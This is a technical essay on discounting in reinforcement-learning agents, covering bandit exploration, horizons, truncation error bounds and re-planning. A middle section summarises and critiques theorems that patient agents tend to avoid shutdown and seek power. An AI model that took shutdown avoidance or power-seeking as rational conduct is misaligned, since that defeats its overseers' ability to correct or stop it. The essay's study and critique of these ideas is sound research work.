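With $\gamma$ above $26/27 \approx 0.963$ the agent would try the arm. But a higher factor only moves the problem to longer odds. The agent refuses to experiment whenever the probability that the arm is good lies below

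$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.9\,\gamma},$$

which is 31% at $\gamma = 0.95$, 8.3% at 0.99 and 0.9% at 0.999. The threshold reaches zero only at $\gamma = 1$.

Hutter cites the general result that for any $\gamma$ below 1, the Bayes-optimal policy can get stuck on an inferior arm. (A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected discounted reward given the agent's beliefs, which the agent updates by the rules of probability.) With random payoffs, the agent may try a good arm at first and then abandon it after a run of bad luck. It then receives no evidence that could correct the mistake.

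Researchers often measure performance in bandit problems by regret, the total shortfall from always pulling the best arm. In the example, the agent that never experiments loses 0.1 per cycle with probability 25%, so its expected regret is 25 after 1,000 cycles and 25,000 after a million. An agent that pulls the unknown arm once has an expected regret of 0.675, however long it lives. Lattimore and Hutter describe the same contrast for bandits with random payoffs. The Bayesian policy with geometric discounting has linear regret, which grows in proportion to the number of cycles. Other algorithms achieve logarithmic regret, which only doubles between a thousand cycles and a million.

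Yet the agent makes no mistake by its own measure. Pulling the unknown arm lowers its expected reward in the current cycle from 0.9 to 0.25, and this cycle carries 5% of the total weight, so the weighted loss is 0.0325. The later cycles carry the other 95%, and the expected gain in each is 0.025, so the weighted gain is only 0.02375. The choice is a mistake when measured by regret, because a shortfall in cycle 1,000,000 then counts as much as one in cycle 1.

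Without discounting, the experiment takes 27 cycles on average to recover the reward it gives up. An agent that really has a life expectancy of 19 cycles is right not to experiment. But if its designer chose a discount factor of 0.95 for convenience and will run it for years, the agent has solved a different problem from the one the designer cares about. Lattimore and Hutter note that more far-sighted weights can fix this, and that under certain conditions a Bayesian agent then has regret that grows more slowly than the number of cycles. One such scheme lets the agent look further ahead as it ages.

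### Every horizon is too short for some task

An agent's effective horizon is the number of coming cycles that carry a given share of the remaining weight. At $\gamma = 0.95$, half of the weight lies in the next 14 cycles and 64% in the next 20. Hutter writes that such an agent won't plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. He objects to geometric discounting because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe, where neither player makes more than five moves, but not for chess.

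Such a task is easy to construct for any given $\gamma$. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) gives an example in which an agent can take a slightly reduced reward, $1-\varepsilon$, or wait for the full reward. Suppose it can start earning $1-\varepsilon$ per cycle immediately, or earn nothing for one cycle and 1 per cycle afterwards. Starting immediately is worth $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ and waiting is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent waits only if $\gamma > 1-\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, it refuses to wait a single cycle for an improvement that would last forever. Without discounting, waiting would give the larger total after 2,000 cycles.

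If we fix the task first, a high enough discount factor usually exists. In a world with finitely many states, Blackwell proved in 1962 that the best policy stops changing once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Turner adds that as $\gamma$ rises, two given courses of action can swap rank at most $2|S|-2$ times, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The settler and the explorer swap once, at 0.9983. But if we fix $\gamma$ first, there is always a task whose last swap comes at a higher $\gamma$.

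The chess example is less convincing as an argument about $\gamma$. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the agent can calculate perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a win 40 moves away has a tiny weight, but the agent still tries to win because there is no other reward to pursue. The discount factor does affect how much risk it accepts to win sooner. If it can choose between a 50% chance of winning in 10 moves and a certain win in 12, it takes the certain win at $\gamma = 0.95$, because $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ is more than 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it takes the 50% chance, because $0.5^2 = 0.25$ is less than 0.5.

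Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, distinguishes two kinds of far-sightedness, having a high discount factor and being able to plan many steps ahead. A chess player who can calculate only a few moves ahead will play badly. A low discount factor makes an agent neglect distant rewards only when nearer ones compete with them, for example if a chess player also earned points for capturing pieces.

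Hutter argues that the obvious remedy, pushing $\gamma$ towards 1, can lead to a very poor policy in the limit, as it does for the agent that postpones collecting its reward forever. We would therefore have to fix some $\gamma$ below 1 in advance, and he sees no principled way to choose it. This is a serious problem for Legg and Hutter, who want one definition of intelligence that covers all tasks. They complain that geometric discounting turns the question of how to weigh near rewards against distant ones into a parameter without answering it. The problem is much smaller when building an agent for a single known task, because any $\gamma$ above that task's last swap will do.

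### When patience favours keeping options open

Turner asks what we can predict about an agent's behaviour when we don't know its rewards. He uses the example of someone who can either attend college and then choose between two careers, or attend trade school, which we can assume leads to a third. If each career is equally likely to be the person's favourite and only the career matters, college is the better choice with probability 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2, without further information, if only the coming year matters, because the number of careers is then irrelevant.

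Turner makes this idea precise for Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action. The processes have finitely many states, each with a reward. Turner draws these rewards at random and calculates how often each action is optimal.

For example, suppose that an agent can switch itself off for good, or walk through a corridor and then stay in any one of nine rooms. Let the off state, the corridor and the nine rooms have independent rewards, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Write $x$ for the reward of being off, $c$ for that of the corridor, and $M$ for that of the best room. Switching off has the value $x$, and continuing has the value $(1-\gamma)c + \gamma M$. The chance that $x$ is smaller than some number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the probability that continuing is better equals its expected value.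 The best of $n$ such random rewards averages $n/(n+1)$, which gives

$$P(\text{continuing is better}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12 + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{9}{10} = 0.5 + 0.4\,\gamma.$$

A fully myopic agent ($\gamma = 0$) continues with probability 50%. This probability rises to 70% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 88% at $\gamma = 0.95$, and it approaches 90% as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With two rooms instead of nine, the probability that switching off is better is $(3-\gamma)/6$, which falls from 1/2 at $\gamma = 0$ toward 1/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner gives the same expression for one action in an example with three possible paths.

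Turner also defines the power of a state $s$, roughly the agent's average ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbf{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the random reward function, and $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted sum of rewards any policy can achieve under $R$, with the current reward counted in full. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the result between 0 and 1.

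Power also depends on $\gamma$. Suppose that in one state the agent can enter either of two rooms immediately, while in another it must first spend a cycle in a corridor and can then choose among three rooms. The first state has a power of 2/3 for every $\gamma$. The second has a power of $(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac12 + \gamma\cdot\frac34 = \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{4}$, so the extra room outweighs the delay only if $\gamma$ is above 2/3.

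The best action sometimes leads to a state with less power. Turner gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. In the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the second action is optimal for two thirds of the random reward functions, because it is the more direct route to most of the states where it might be best for the agent to end up.

The 2021 version of the paper, which Turner wrote with four co-authors, contains more general theorems. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and every path in the smaller part has a counterpart in the larger one that differs only in which states it visits. Then, for any reward function and every $\gamma$, the action that leads to the larger part is optimal at least as often as the other across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

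The counterpart must match the original path step by step, because under discounting it matters when the agent visits each state. The nine rooms don't meet this strict condition, because an agent that switches off stays in one state from the next cycle onward, while an agent heading for a room has to pass through the corridor first.

The paper's broader results concern agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Delay then makes no difference, so only the states where the agent ends up matter. Turner and co-authors prove that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they can never leave. Because shutdown is often modelled as such a state, they conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for $\gamma$ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

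### What random rewards can predict

Researchers worried about advanced AI cite these theorems to support the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't show that agents would seek power in a way that threatens humanity. Power in Turner's sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales can seek it too. Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

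Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the agent can stay in any of Dreamland's 90 states and has 9 other destinations, the best destination is in Dreamland with probability 90/99, or 91%. By Turner's reasoning, a patient agent would usually go there, which would give designers an easy way to keep agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would regard the 90 states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

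Thorstad's remaining objection seems to me the most important, because it concerns the random rewards themselves.

An agent acts on the rewards it has, even if most ways of shuffling them would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Training, like upbringing, makes some reward functions far more likely than others.

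In the nine-room example, if the designer fixes the reward for being off at 0.95 and the other rewards stay random, the probability that a very patient agent prefers to continue falls from 90% to $1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$. Patience still has an effect, since a fully myopic agent would continue only 5% of the time. But predicting what a real agent will do requires information about its rewards as well as its discount factor.

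Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. His own model has no discount factor, because the agent cares only about the final outcome. He still finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, which limits what the claim can predict. He expects the claim to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

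Turner and the co-authors had cautioned that trained agents are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extended the theory to agents that don't act optimally. A year later, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the earlier results. Turner wrote that the results were correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because they rest on an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

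## How much do the first steps decide, and when can the rest be dropped?

An agent with two actions can choose among $2^{90}$ action sequences over 90 cycles, which is about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$. A planner that searches through possible futures therefore has to stop somewhere. Truncation means leaving all rewards after some cycle out of the calculation. Whether discounting can justify this by giving distant rewards tiny weights depends on the total weight beyond the cut and on what the agent will do when it gets there.

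### The share of the first n steps

The geometric tail weight is $\Gamma_k = \gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, so dividing $\Gamma_{n+1}$ by the total weight $\Gamma_1$ leaves $\gamma^n$. The first $n$ cycles therefore carry the share

$$1-\gamma^n$$

of the total weight. To reach a share $s$, we need $\gamma^n \le 1-s$, so the number of cycles is

$$n = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-s}}{\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}},$$

rounded up.

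| Share of the weight | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 69 | 693 |
| 90% | 4 | 45 | 230 | 2,302 |
| 99% | 7 | 90 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 135 | 688 | 6,905 |

At $\gamma = 0.95$, the remaining weight falls to about a tenth every 45 cycles, so going from 99% to 99.9% of the total weight takes as many cycles as going from 90% to 99%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes these cycle counts about five times larger.

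### What "horizon" can mean

Hutter defines the effective horizon by half of the remaining weight. In cycle $k$, it is the smallest $h$ for which $\Gamma_{k+h} \le \frac12\Gamma_k$. Geometric weights give

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

which is 13.5 at $\gamma = 0.95$, or 14 whole cycles. The introduction to Hutter's paper instead gives the horizon as roughly $\ln(1/\gamma)$. This must be a misprint, because it comes to 0.05 cycles at $\gamma = 0.95$ and shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. The table later in the same paper has the correct formula.

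Many authors use $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the horizon, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Hutter calls it the quasi-horizon and defines it for any weights as $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$. It is the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if every cycle used up as much as the next one. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the cycles within this horizon hold 64% of the weight, and the share falls toward $1-1/e \approx 63\%$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If we treat the weights as a probability distribution over future cycles, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the mean and Hutter's effective horizon is the median. The mean is larger because the distribution has a long tail.

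Neither number is a safe place to cut off a calculation, since a third or more of the weight lies beyond it. For that purpose, researchers choose an acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and look for the point where the remaining share has fallen to $\varepsilon$. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses the formula

$$H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{4V_{\max}}{\varepsilon},$$

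rounded up, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible discounted total. At most $\varepsilon/4$ of the total then lies beyond $H$. Because $1-\gamma$ is slightly smaller than $\ln(1/\gamma)$, the formula errs on the side of caution. At $\gamma = 0.95$, it asks for 93 cycles to leave no more than 1% of $V_{\max}$, where 90 would do. The paper needs this cut only for its proof, and the learning method it studies plans for an endless future.

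So the same agent, with $\gamma = 0.95$, has a horizon of 14, 20 or 90 cycles, depending on the definition.

### How much truncation can change a value

Suppose two policies take the same actions for the first $k$ cycles and may differ after that. Leike and Hutter, who credit the result to Lattimore, prove that in any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 their values $V_1$ and $V_2$ satisfy

$$|V_1 - V_2| \le \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1}.$$

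As in the proof that a best policy exists, the two policies' expected rewards from the first $k$ cycles are equal and cancel. The later rewards add between 0 and $\Gamma_{k+1}$ to each policy's weighted total, so the totals differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}$. Dividing by the total weight $\Gamma_1$ gives the bound $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$. With geometric weights, this is $\gamma^k$, which is just under 1% after 90 cycles at $\gamma = 0.95$.

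Some environments reach the bound exactly. For example, an environment could give a reward of 0 for $k$ cycles and then either 1 forever or 0 forever, depending on the agent's action in cycle $k+1$.

The bound also tells us how good a truncated plan is. Let $\pi_H$ be a policy that earns as much as possible in the first $H$ cycles and then does anything at all, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. Write $V_H$ for the part of a policy's value that comes from the first $H$ cycles. Then

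$$V(\pi_H) \;\ge\; V_H(\pi_H) \;\ge\; V_H(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - \gamma^H.$$

The first step holds because later rewards are never negative, the second because $\pi_H$ is best over $H$ cycles, and the third because $\pi^*$ can gain at most $\gamma^H$ after cycle $H$.

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) applies the same argument to losses instead of rewards, and shows that the bound can't be improved if the behaviour after the cut is arbitrary. In its example, one option has zero loss in every round and another always has the maximum loss. A planner that looks $T$ rounds ahead picks the zero-loss option for $T$ rounds. If it then switches to the maximum-loss option forever, its extra loss equals the bound.

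The argument also works with several players. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) shows that cutting an endless game after $L$ steps changes each player's total loss by at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$. If no player can gain by changing strategy in the shortened game, none can gain more than this amount by doing so in the endless one. The bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the paper doesn't divide losses by the total weight. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 90$ the bound is about 0.2, which is still 1% of the largest possible total, 20.

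### Weights with longer tails

With Hutter's weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the first $n$ cycles carry $n/(n+1)$ of the total weight. It takes 99 cycles to reach 99%, about as many as at $\gamma = 0.95$. But it takes 999 cycles to reach 99.9% and 9,999 to reach 99.99%, compared with 135 and 180 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Two agents can therefore place 99% of their weight on about the same number of early cycles and still give very different weights to the far future.

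The near-harmonic weights $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ are more extreme. They have to start at cycle 2, because $\ln 1 = 0$. The first weight is 49% of the total and about 113 cycles make up 90%, but reaching 99% takes about $4 \times 10^{20}$ cycles. A machine that completed a billion cycles per second would need about 12,000 years to get that far. In practice, a planner that uses these weights can't drop the tail and keep the error below 1%.

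Mandal and colleagues treat the weights as the chances that a session is still running. Their learning algorithm finds a step $N$ from which the remaining weights total at most some small number $\Delta$. It plans only up to $N$, assumes the best possible outcome after that, and takes arbitrary actions if a session lasts longer. The more sessions the algorithm handles, the smaller $\Delta$ must be to keep its regret low. Having a million times as many sessions adds about 269 steps to $N$ with geometric weights at $\gamma = 0.95$, but makes $N$ about 100 times larger with the weights $1/h^2$.

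### A tiny tail can decide the choice

The truncation bound limits how much the tail can change a policy's value, but even a tiny difference in value can determine which policy is best. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths in its first cycle and cannot go back. Both give zero reward for 200 cycles. After that, one gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and the other still gives zero. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the values of the paths are 0.000035 and 0. An exact calculation finds the better path, but a planner that stops at cycle 90 calculates a value of 0 for both and may pick either.

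The wrong choice barely lowers the agent's discounted return. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, warn that such a small loss doesn't mean the agent has nearly succeeded. If the whole task is to reach a goal, a policy that never reaches it can have almost the same return as the best policy when the discount factor is low. They advise designers to choose rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors don't hide this difference.

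Leike and Hutter construct a case in which every policy is optimal. Their agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles, so all later weights are zero, and it is uncertain which environment it is in. They choose its initial beliefs so that the environment seems to scramble its first $m$ actions with a random key. If each action is 0 or 1, for example, the agent considers every possible pattern of flipped actions equally likely. It therefore expects the same rewards over its lifetime whatever it does. Leike and Hutter call the construction unnatural, partly because it requires beliefs tailored to $m$. If the lifetime increases and the beliefs stay the same, the result no longer holds.

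#### Near ties

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause similar trouble. Value iteration, a standard planning method, calculates the best total for one cycle, uses it to calculate the best total for two, and so on. After $H$ rounds, it has found the best first action for an agent with $H$ cycles to live. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) shows with a three-state example that the number of rounds needed to find the best action for an endless life has no general limit.

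In their example, the agent can take a lump sum now and nothing afterwards, or receive 1 in every cycle starting with the next. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the endless stream is worth 19. The lump sum is $19(1-d)$ for some small $d > 0$, so the stream is slightly better. (Dividing every reward by 19 would bring them all into the usual range without affecting the choice.) A planner that counts only the first $j$ payments values the stream at $19(1-0.95^j)$, so it prefers the lump sum until $0.95^j$ falls to $d$. If the lump sum is 1% smaller than the stream, the planner must count 90 payments to choose correctly. If it is 0.01% smaller, the planner must count 180, and the number grows without limit as $d$ shrinks.

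The loss from the mistake shrinks at the same rate, since choosing the lump sum gives up only the fraction $d$ of the best total. This is why approximate planning is much easier than exact planning. In *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, Feinberg and He (2020) prove bounds on the computation value iteration needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The bounds depend on the discount factor, the size of the rewards, the acceptable error and the number of states and actions, but not on how close the options are in value.

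In any given problem with finitely many states and actions, an agent can be sure of choosing an exactly optimal action if it looks far enough ahead. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, call the required number of rounds the turnpike integer. From that number onward, value iteration finds only policies that are optimal for an endless life. Before then, it may find an optimal policy and later switch to a worse one. For sufficiently small discount factors, the turnpike integer is at most the number of states, but near some discount factors it can grow without limit.

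Legg and Hutter's two agents show how this can happen. The settler earns 0.9 in every cycle, while the explorer earns 0.2 for 80 cycles and 1 after that. A planner that looks $H$ cycles ahead, with $H$ above 80, prefers exploring if

$$0.2\,(1-\gamma^{80}) + (\gamma^{80}-\gamma^H) > 0.9\,(1-\gamma^H), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma^H < 8\gamma^{80}-7.$$

Without discounting, 641 cycles of lookahead are enough. The planner needs 955 at $\gamma = 0.999$, 2,041 at 0.9984 and 3,274 at 0.99834. The number keeps growing as $\gamma$ falls toward about 0.99833, where the two agents have the same value. So a planner may need a longer lookahead at a lower discount factor, even though a lower factor puts less weight on the future.

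### A small share of the weight can be most of the reward

The share $\gamma^n$ is a share of the weight, not of the reward the agent collects. An agent that earns nothing for 90 cycles and 1 per cycle afterwards has a value of about 0.0099 at $\gamma = 0.95$, all of it from the last 1% of the weight. Truncating after 90 cycles gives an error below 0.01, as the bound guarantees, but that error is the agent's entire value.

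If rewards grow without a ceiling, the bound doesn't apply. When rewards grow by a factor $g$ per cycle, the discounted rewards shrink by a factor of $\gamma g$ instead of $\gamma$, so the first $n$ cycles contribute $1-(\gamma g)^n$ of the total. At $\gamma = 0.97$, constant rewards reach 99% of their total in 152 cycles. With 2% growth this takes 433 cycles, and with 3% growth it takes 5,115. If rewards grow by 3% per cycle, a modeler who assumes they are constant and stops after 152 cycles counts only 13% of the total.

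### Planning afresh in every cycle

So far, the agent has planned once and then followed its plan. In practice, many planners look a fixed number of cycles ahead, take only the first action, and then plan again from the resulting state. Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021), in *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, describe this rolling-horizon procedure and test it on planning power generation from water and fuel. They ask how few cycles ahead the planner can look while keeping the loss below a chosen $\varepsilon$.

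Hutter shows that without discounting, an agent that keeps re-planning can fail to ever carry out its plans. Suppose the agent in his postponement example looks two cycles ahead and weights both equally. In cycle $k$, it can get $(k-1)/k$ by acting now or $k/(k+1)$ by acting in the next cycle, so it plans to wait once and then act. One cycle later it makes the same comparison and postpones again, so it never acts.

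In this example, geometric discounting solves the problem even with a window of two cycles. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent acts in cycle 5, as it would if it planned for an endless life.

#### How errors add up

Singh and Yee prove a general bound on the loss from acting on inaccurate estimates. They use plain discounted sums, in which the first reward counts in full and the largest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. In each state, their agent takes the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated total from the next state onward.

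Suppose that no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. At worst, the agent overestimates the action it takes by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and underestimates a better one by $\gamma\varepsilon$, so a single choice costs at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. Let $L$ be the largest loss it can suffer from any starting state. After one bad choice, it goes on choosing in the same way, so it can lose up to $L$ again, one cycle later. Hence

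$$L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

We can apply this to an agent with a window of $H$ cycles. Its current action takes up one of them, so its estimates cover the $H-1$ cycles after that. If it counts everything beyond the window as zero, each estimate is too low by an amount between 0 and $\gamma^{H-1}/(1-\gamma)$. Adding half of that maximum to every estimate would not change any choice, and it would make the errors equally large in both directions, with $\varepsilon = \gamma^{H-1}/(2(1-\gamma))$. The loss is then at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)^2$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ puts it on the usual scale from 0 to 1:

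$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the bound for planning once, because the agent can repeat its mistake in every cycle. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent now needs a window of 149 cycles instead of 90 to guarantee a loss of at most 1%. At 0.99 it needs 917 instead of 459, and at 0.999, 11,508 instead of 4,603.

#### Why 90 cycles can still be enough

An agent that counts the tail as zero can use a shorter window. Chang and Marcus (2001), in *Markov Games*, prove a sharper bound for two-player games, and a single agent is the special case in which the opponent has no choices. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent counts everything beyond its window of $H$ cycles as zero, re-planning in every cycle loses at most $\gamma^H$ on the usual scale. At $\gamma = 0.95$, 90 cycles are enough to keep the loss below 0.01.

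The reason is that such an agent never replaces its plan with a worse one. When the window moves forward by a cycle, it still covers everything that remains of the old plan and adds one more cycle, whose reward can't be negative. Let $W$ be the total the agent expects within its current window, and $W'$ the expected total within the next window. If $r$ is the expected reward in between, then

$$W \le r + \gamma W'.$$

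An agent that collects nothing must therefore expect at least $W/\gamma$ from its next plan, an increase of 5.3% per cycle at $\gamma = 0.95$. These increases cannot continue forever, because the total reward in a window is bounded. The agent ends up with at least $W$ on average, which is within $\gamma^H$ of the best value after the usual scaling. Without discounting, $W'$ only has to be as large as $W$, so Hutter's agent can postpone acting forever.

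#### When a better guess makes things worse

Many planners replace the dropped tail with a guess. Chess programs, for example, score the position at the end of their search. Chang (2022), in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, calls the choice of this guess "a critical issue", even though the error it causes shrinks with $\gamma^H$. The calculation that gave 149 cycles also covers any guess between zero and the true value, and for such guesses the longer window can be necessary.

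In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer (2012) constructs an example in which the loss reaches the larger bound. We can adapt it to an agent at the start of a road that takes 90 cycles to walk. The agent earns 1 per cycle on the road and at its far end, and 0.803 per cycle while it waits at the start. It looks 90 cycles ahead at $\gamma = 0.95$. Its estimates of what lies beyond that window are exact, except that it believes the far end is worthless.

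If the agent sets off now, its window ends at the far end of the road. It estimates a total loss of 20 there, which after 90 cycles of discounting counts as 0.198. If it waits one cycle, it loses only 0.197, and the window ends just before the place where it expects that loss. So it plans to wait once and then walk. It makes the same plan every cycle, so it waits forever. Its value is 0.803 when it could be 1, a loss of almost 20%. An agent that counted everything beyond its window as zero would set off at once, even though its estimates are much less accurate.

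Scherrer's remedy is to re-plan less often. The agent follows all $H$ steps of its plan in order, then repeats the same plan from the start. It loses little flexibility, because each step is a rule that covers every state. The bound falls to $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma^H)$, which is just under 1% when $H$ is 90 cycles and $\gamma = 0.95$. In the road example, the agent now waits once and then starts walking.

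### When the agent reaches the tail

At $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent in cycle 1 gives 1% of its total weight to the rewards from cycle 91 onward. When it reaches cycle 91, it gives all of its weight to those same rewards. The reward of cycle 100 has a 0.03% share of the total weight in cycle 1 and a 5% share when the agent reaches cycle 100.

A policy can therefore have a high value at the start and be useless later. Suppose an agent could earn 1 in every cycle, but its policy makes 90 good moves and then earns nothing. Its value is 0.99 in cycle 1, 0.87 in cycle 51, 0.40 in cycle 81 and 0 from cycle 91 onward. Leike and Hutter's definition of an optimal policy excludes such policies because it requires the highest possible value after every history. An agent that re-plans in every cycle, looking 90 cycles ahead and counting all later rewards as zero, comes within 1% of this standard at any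 age.

Re-planning doesn't protect the agent from choices it can't undo. With the two paths that both give no reward for 200 cycles, an agent that plans only 90 cycles ahead may choose the one that never gives any. In cycle 201 it still follows the best policy available to it, since nothing it can do from there earns any reward. It therefore satisfies the 1% guarantee in every cycle, because the guarantee compares it only with the best it could do from its current position.

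If $\gamma$ is a survival probability, this hardly matters, because only about 1 in 28,500 agents survives past cycle 200. But an agent that never stops is certain to reach cycle 201, and it will earn nothing from then on.

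## Can an agent grow more far-sighted with age and still keep its plans?

With geometric discounting and a fixed $\gamma$, an agent never becomes more far-sighted. At $\gamma = 0.95$, about half of the remaining weight lies in the next 14 cycles, whether the agent is in cycle 1 or cycle 1,000,000. We could raise $\gamma$ as the agent ages, but it might then abandon its own plans. Suppose it can have a reward of 100 in cycle 3 or 110 in cycle 4. At $\gamma = 0.75$, the extra cycle of delay reduces the 110 to 82.5, so the agent plans to take the 100. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.95 by cycle 3, the 110 counts for 104.5 and the agent decides to wait, although it has learned nothing new. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) uses the same numbers for the opposite case, an agent that becomes less patient and gives up its plan to wait.

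An agent is time-consistent if it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Hutter notes that changing $\gamma$ with age makes an agent time-inconsistent. But he describes other weights that make an agent more far-sighted as it ages and still keep it time-consistent.

### Delay from now and calendar date

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz considers how much weight he gives today to the pleasure of drinking champagne on September 26. That weight might depend on how far away the date is, or on the date itself, which is his birthday. As September approaches, only a weight based on delay changes.

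Sliding weights depend only on the delay from now, so the agent applies the same list of weights in every cycle, starting with the current one. Date-tied weights are attached to particular cycles, so cycle 100 has the same weight $\gamma_{100}$ whether the agent is in cycle 1 or cycle 99. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, compares sliding weights to time on a stopwatch, which the agent restarts in every cycle.

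Lattimore and Hutter cover both kinds by writing $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward of cycle $t$, where the superscript $k$ is a label, not a power. Sliding weights depend only on $t-k$, and date-tied weights depend only on $t$. Geometric weights fit both descriptions, because $\gamma^{t-k}$ and $\gamma^t$ differ only by the factor $\gamma^k$, which doesn't affect any choice made in cycle $k$.

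### Twenty dollars now or fifty later

Lattimore and Hutter report that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. In both choices, waiting three more weeks brings $30 more.

Hyperbolic discounting, with the weight $1/(1+\kappa j)$ for a delay of $j$ weeks, reproduces this pattern. With $\kappa = 1$, $50 in three weeks is worth $12.50 now, so the person takes the $20. Three years is 156 weeks, which makes the distant $20 worth $20/157 \approx 0.13$ dollars and the distant $50 worth $50/160 \approx 0.31$. If $n$ weeks remain until the $20 is due, the two options are equally good when

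$$\frac{20}{1+n} = \frac{50}{4+n}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n = 1.$$

The person therefore plans for almost three years to wait for the $50, then gives up in the last week. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the hyperbolic discount rate as $\kappa/(1+\kappa j)$, which falls as the delay $j$ grows. In this example, the rate is 100% per week for immediate rewards and 0.6% per week for rewards three years away. An agent with geometric weights would compare $20 with $50\gamma^3$ however far away the rewards were, so it would never switch.

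The example comes from *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes* (Green, Fristoe and Myerson, 1994), which asked about hypothetical money. *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the delay between the two payments as three months, not three weeks. In another experiment, reported in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shrank.

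#### Do people really change their minds?

Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, objects that most such experiments ask all their questions at one time. Someone who today prefers $20 now to $50 later, but prefers the $50 when both payments are far off, hasn't changed their mind. We can predict a reversal only if we assume that in three years the person will discount delays, measured from that moment, the same way they do today.

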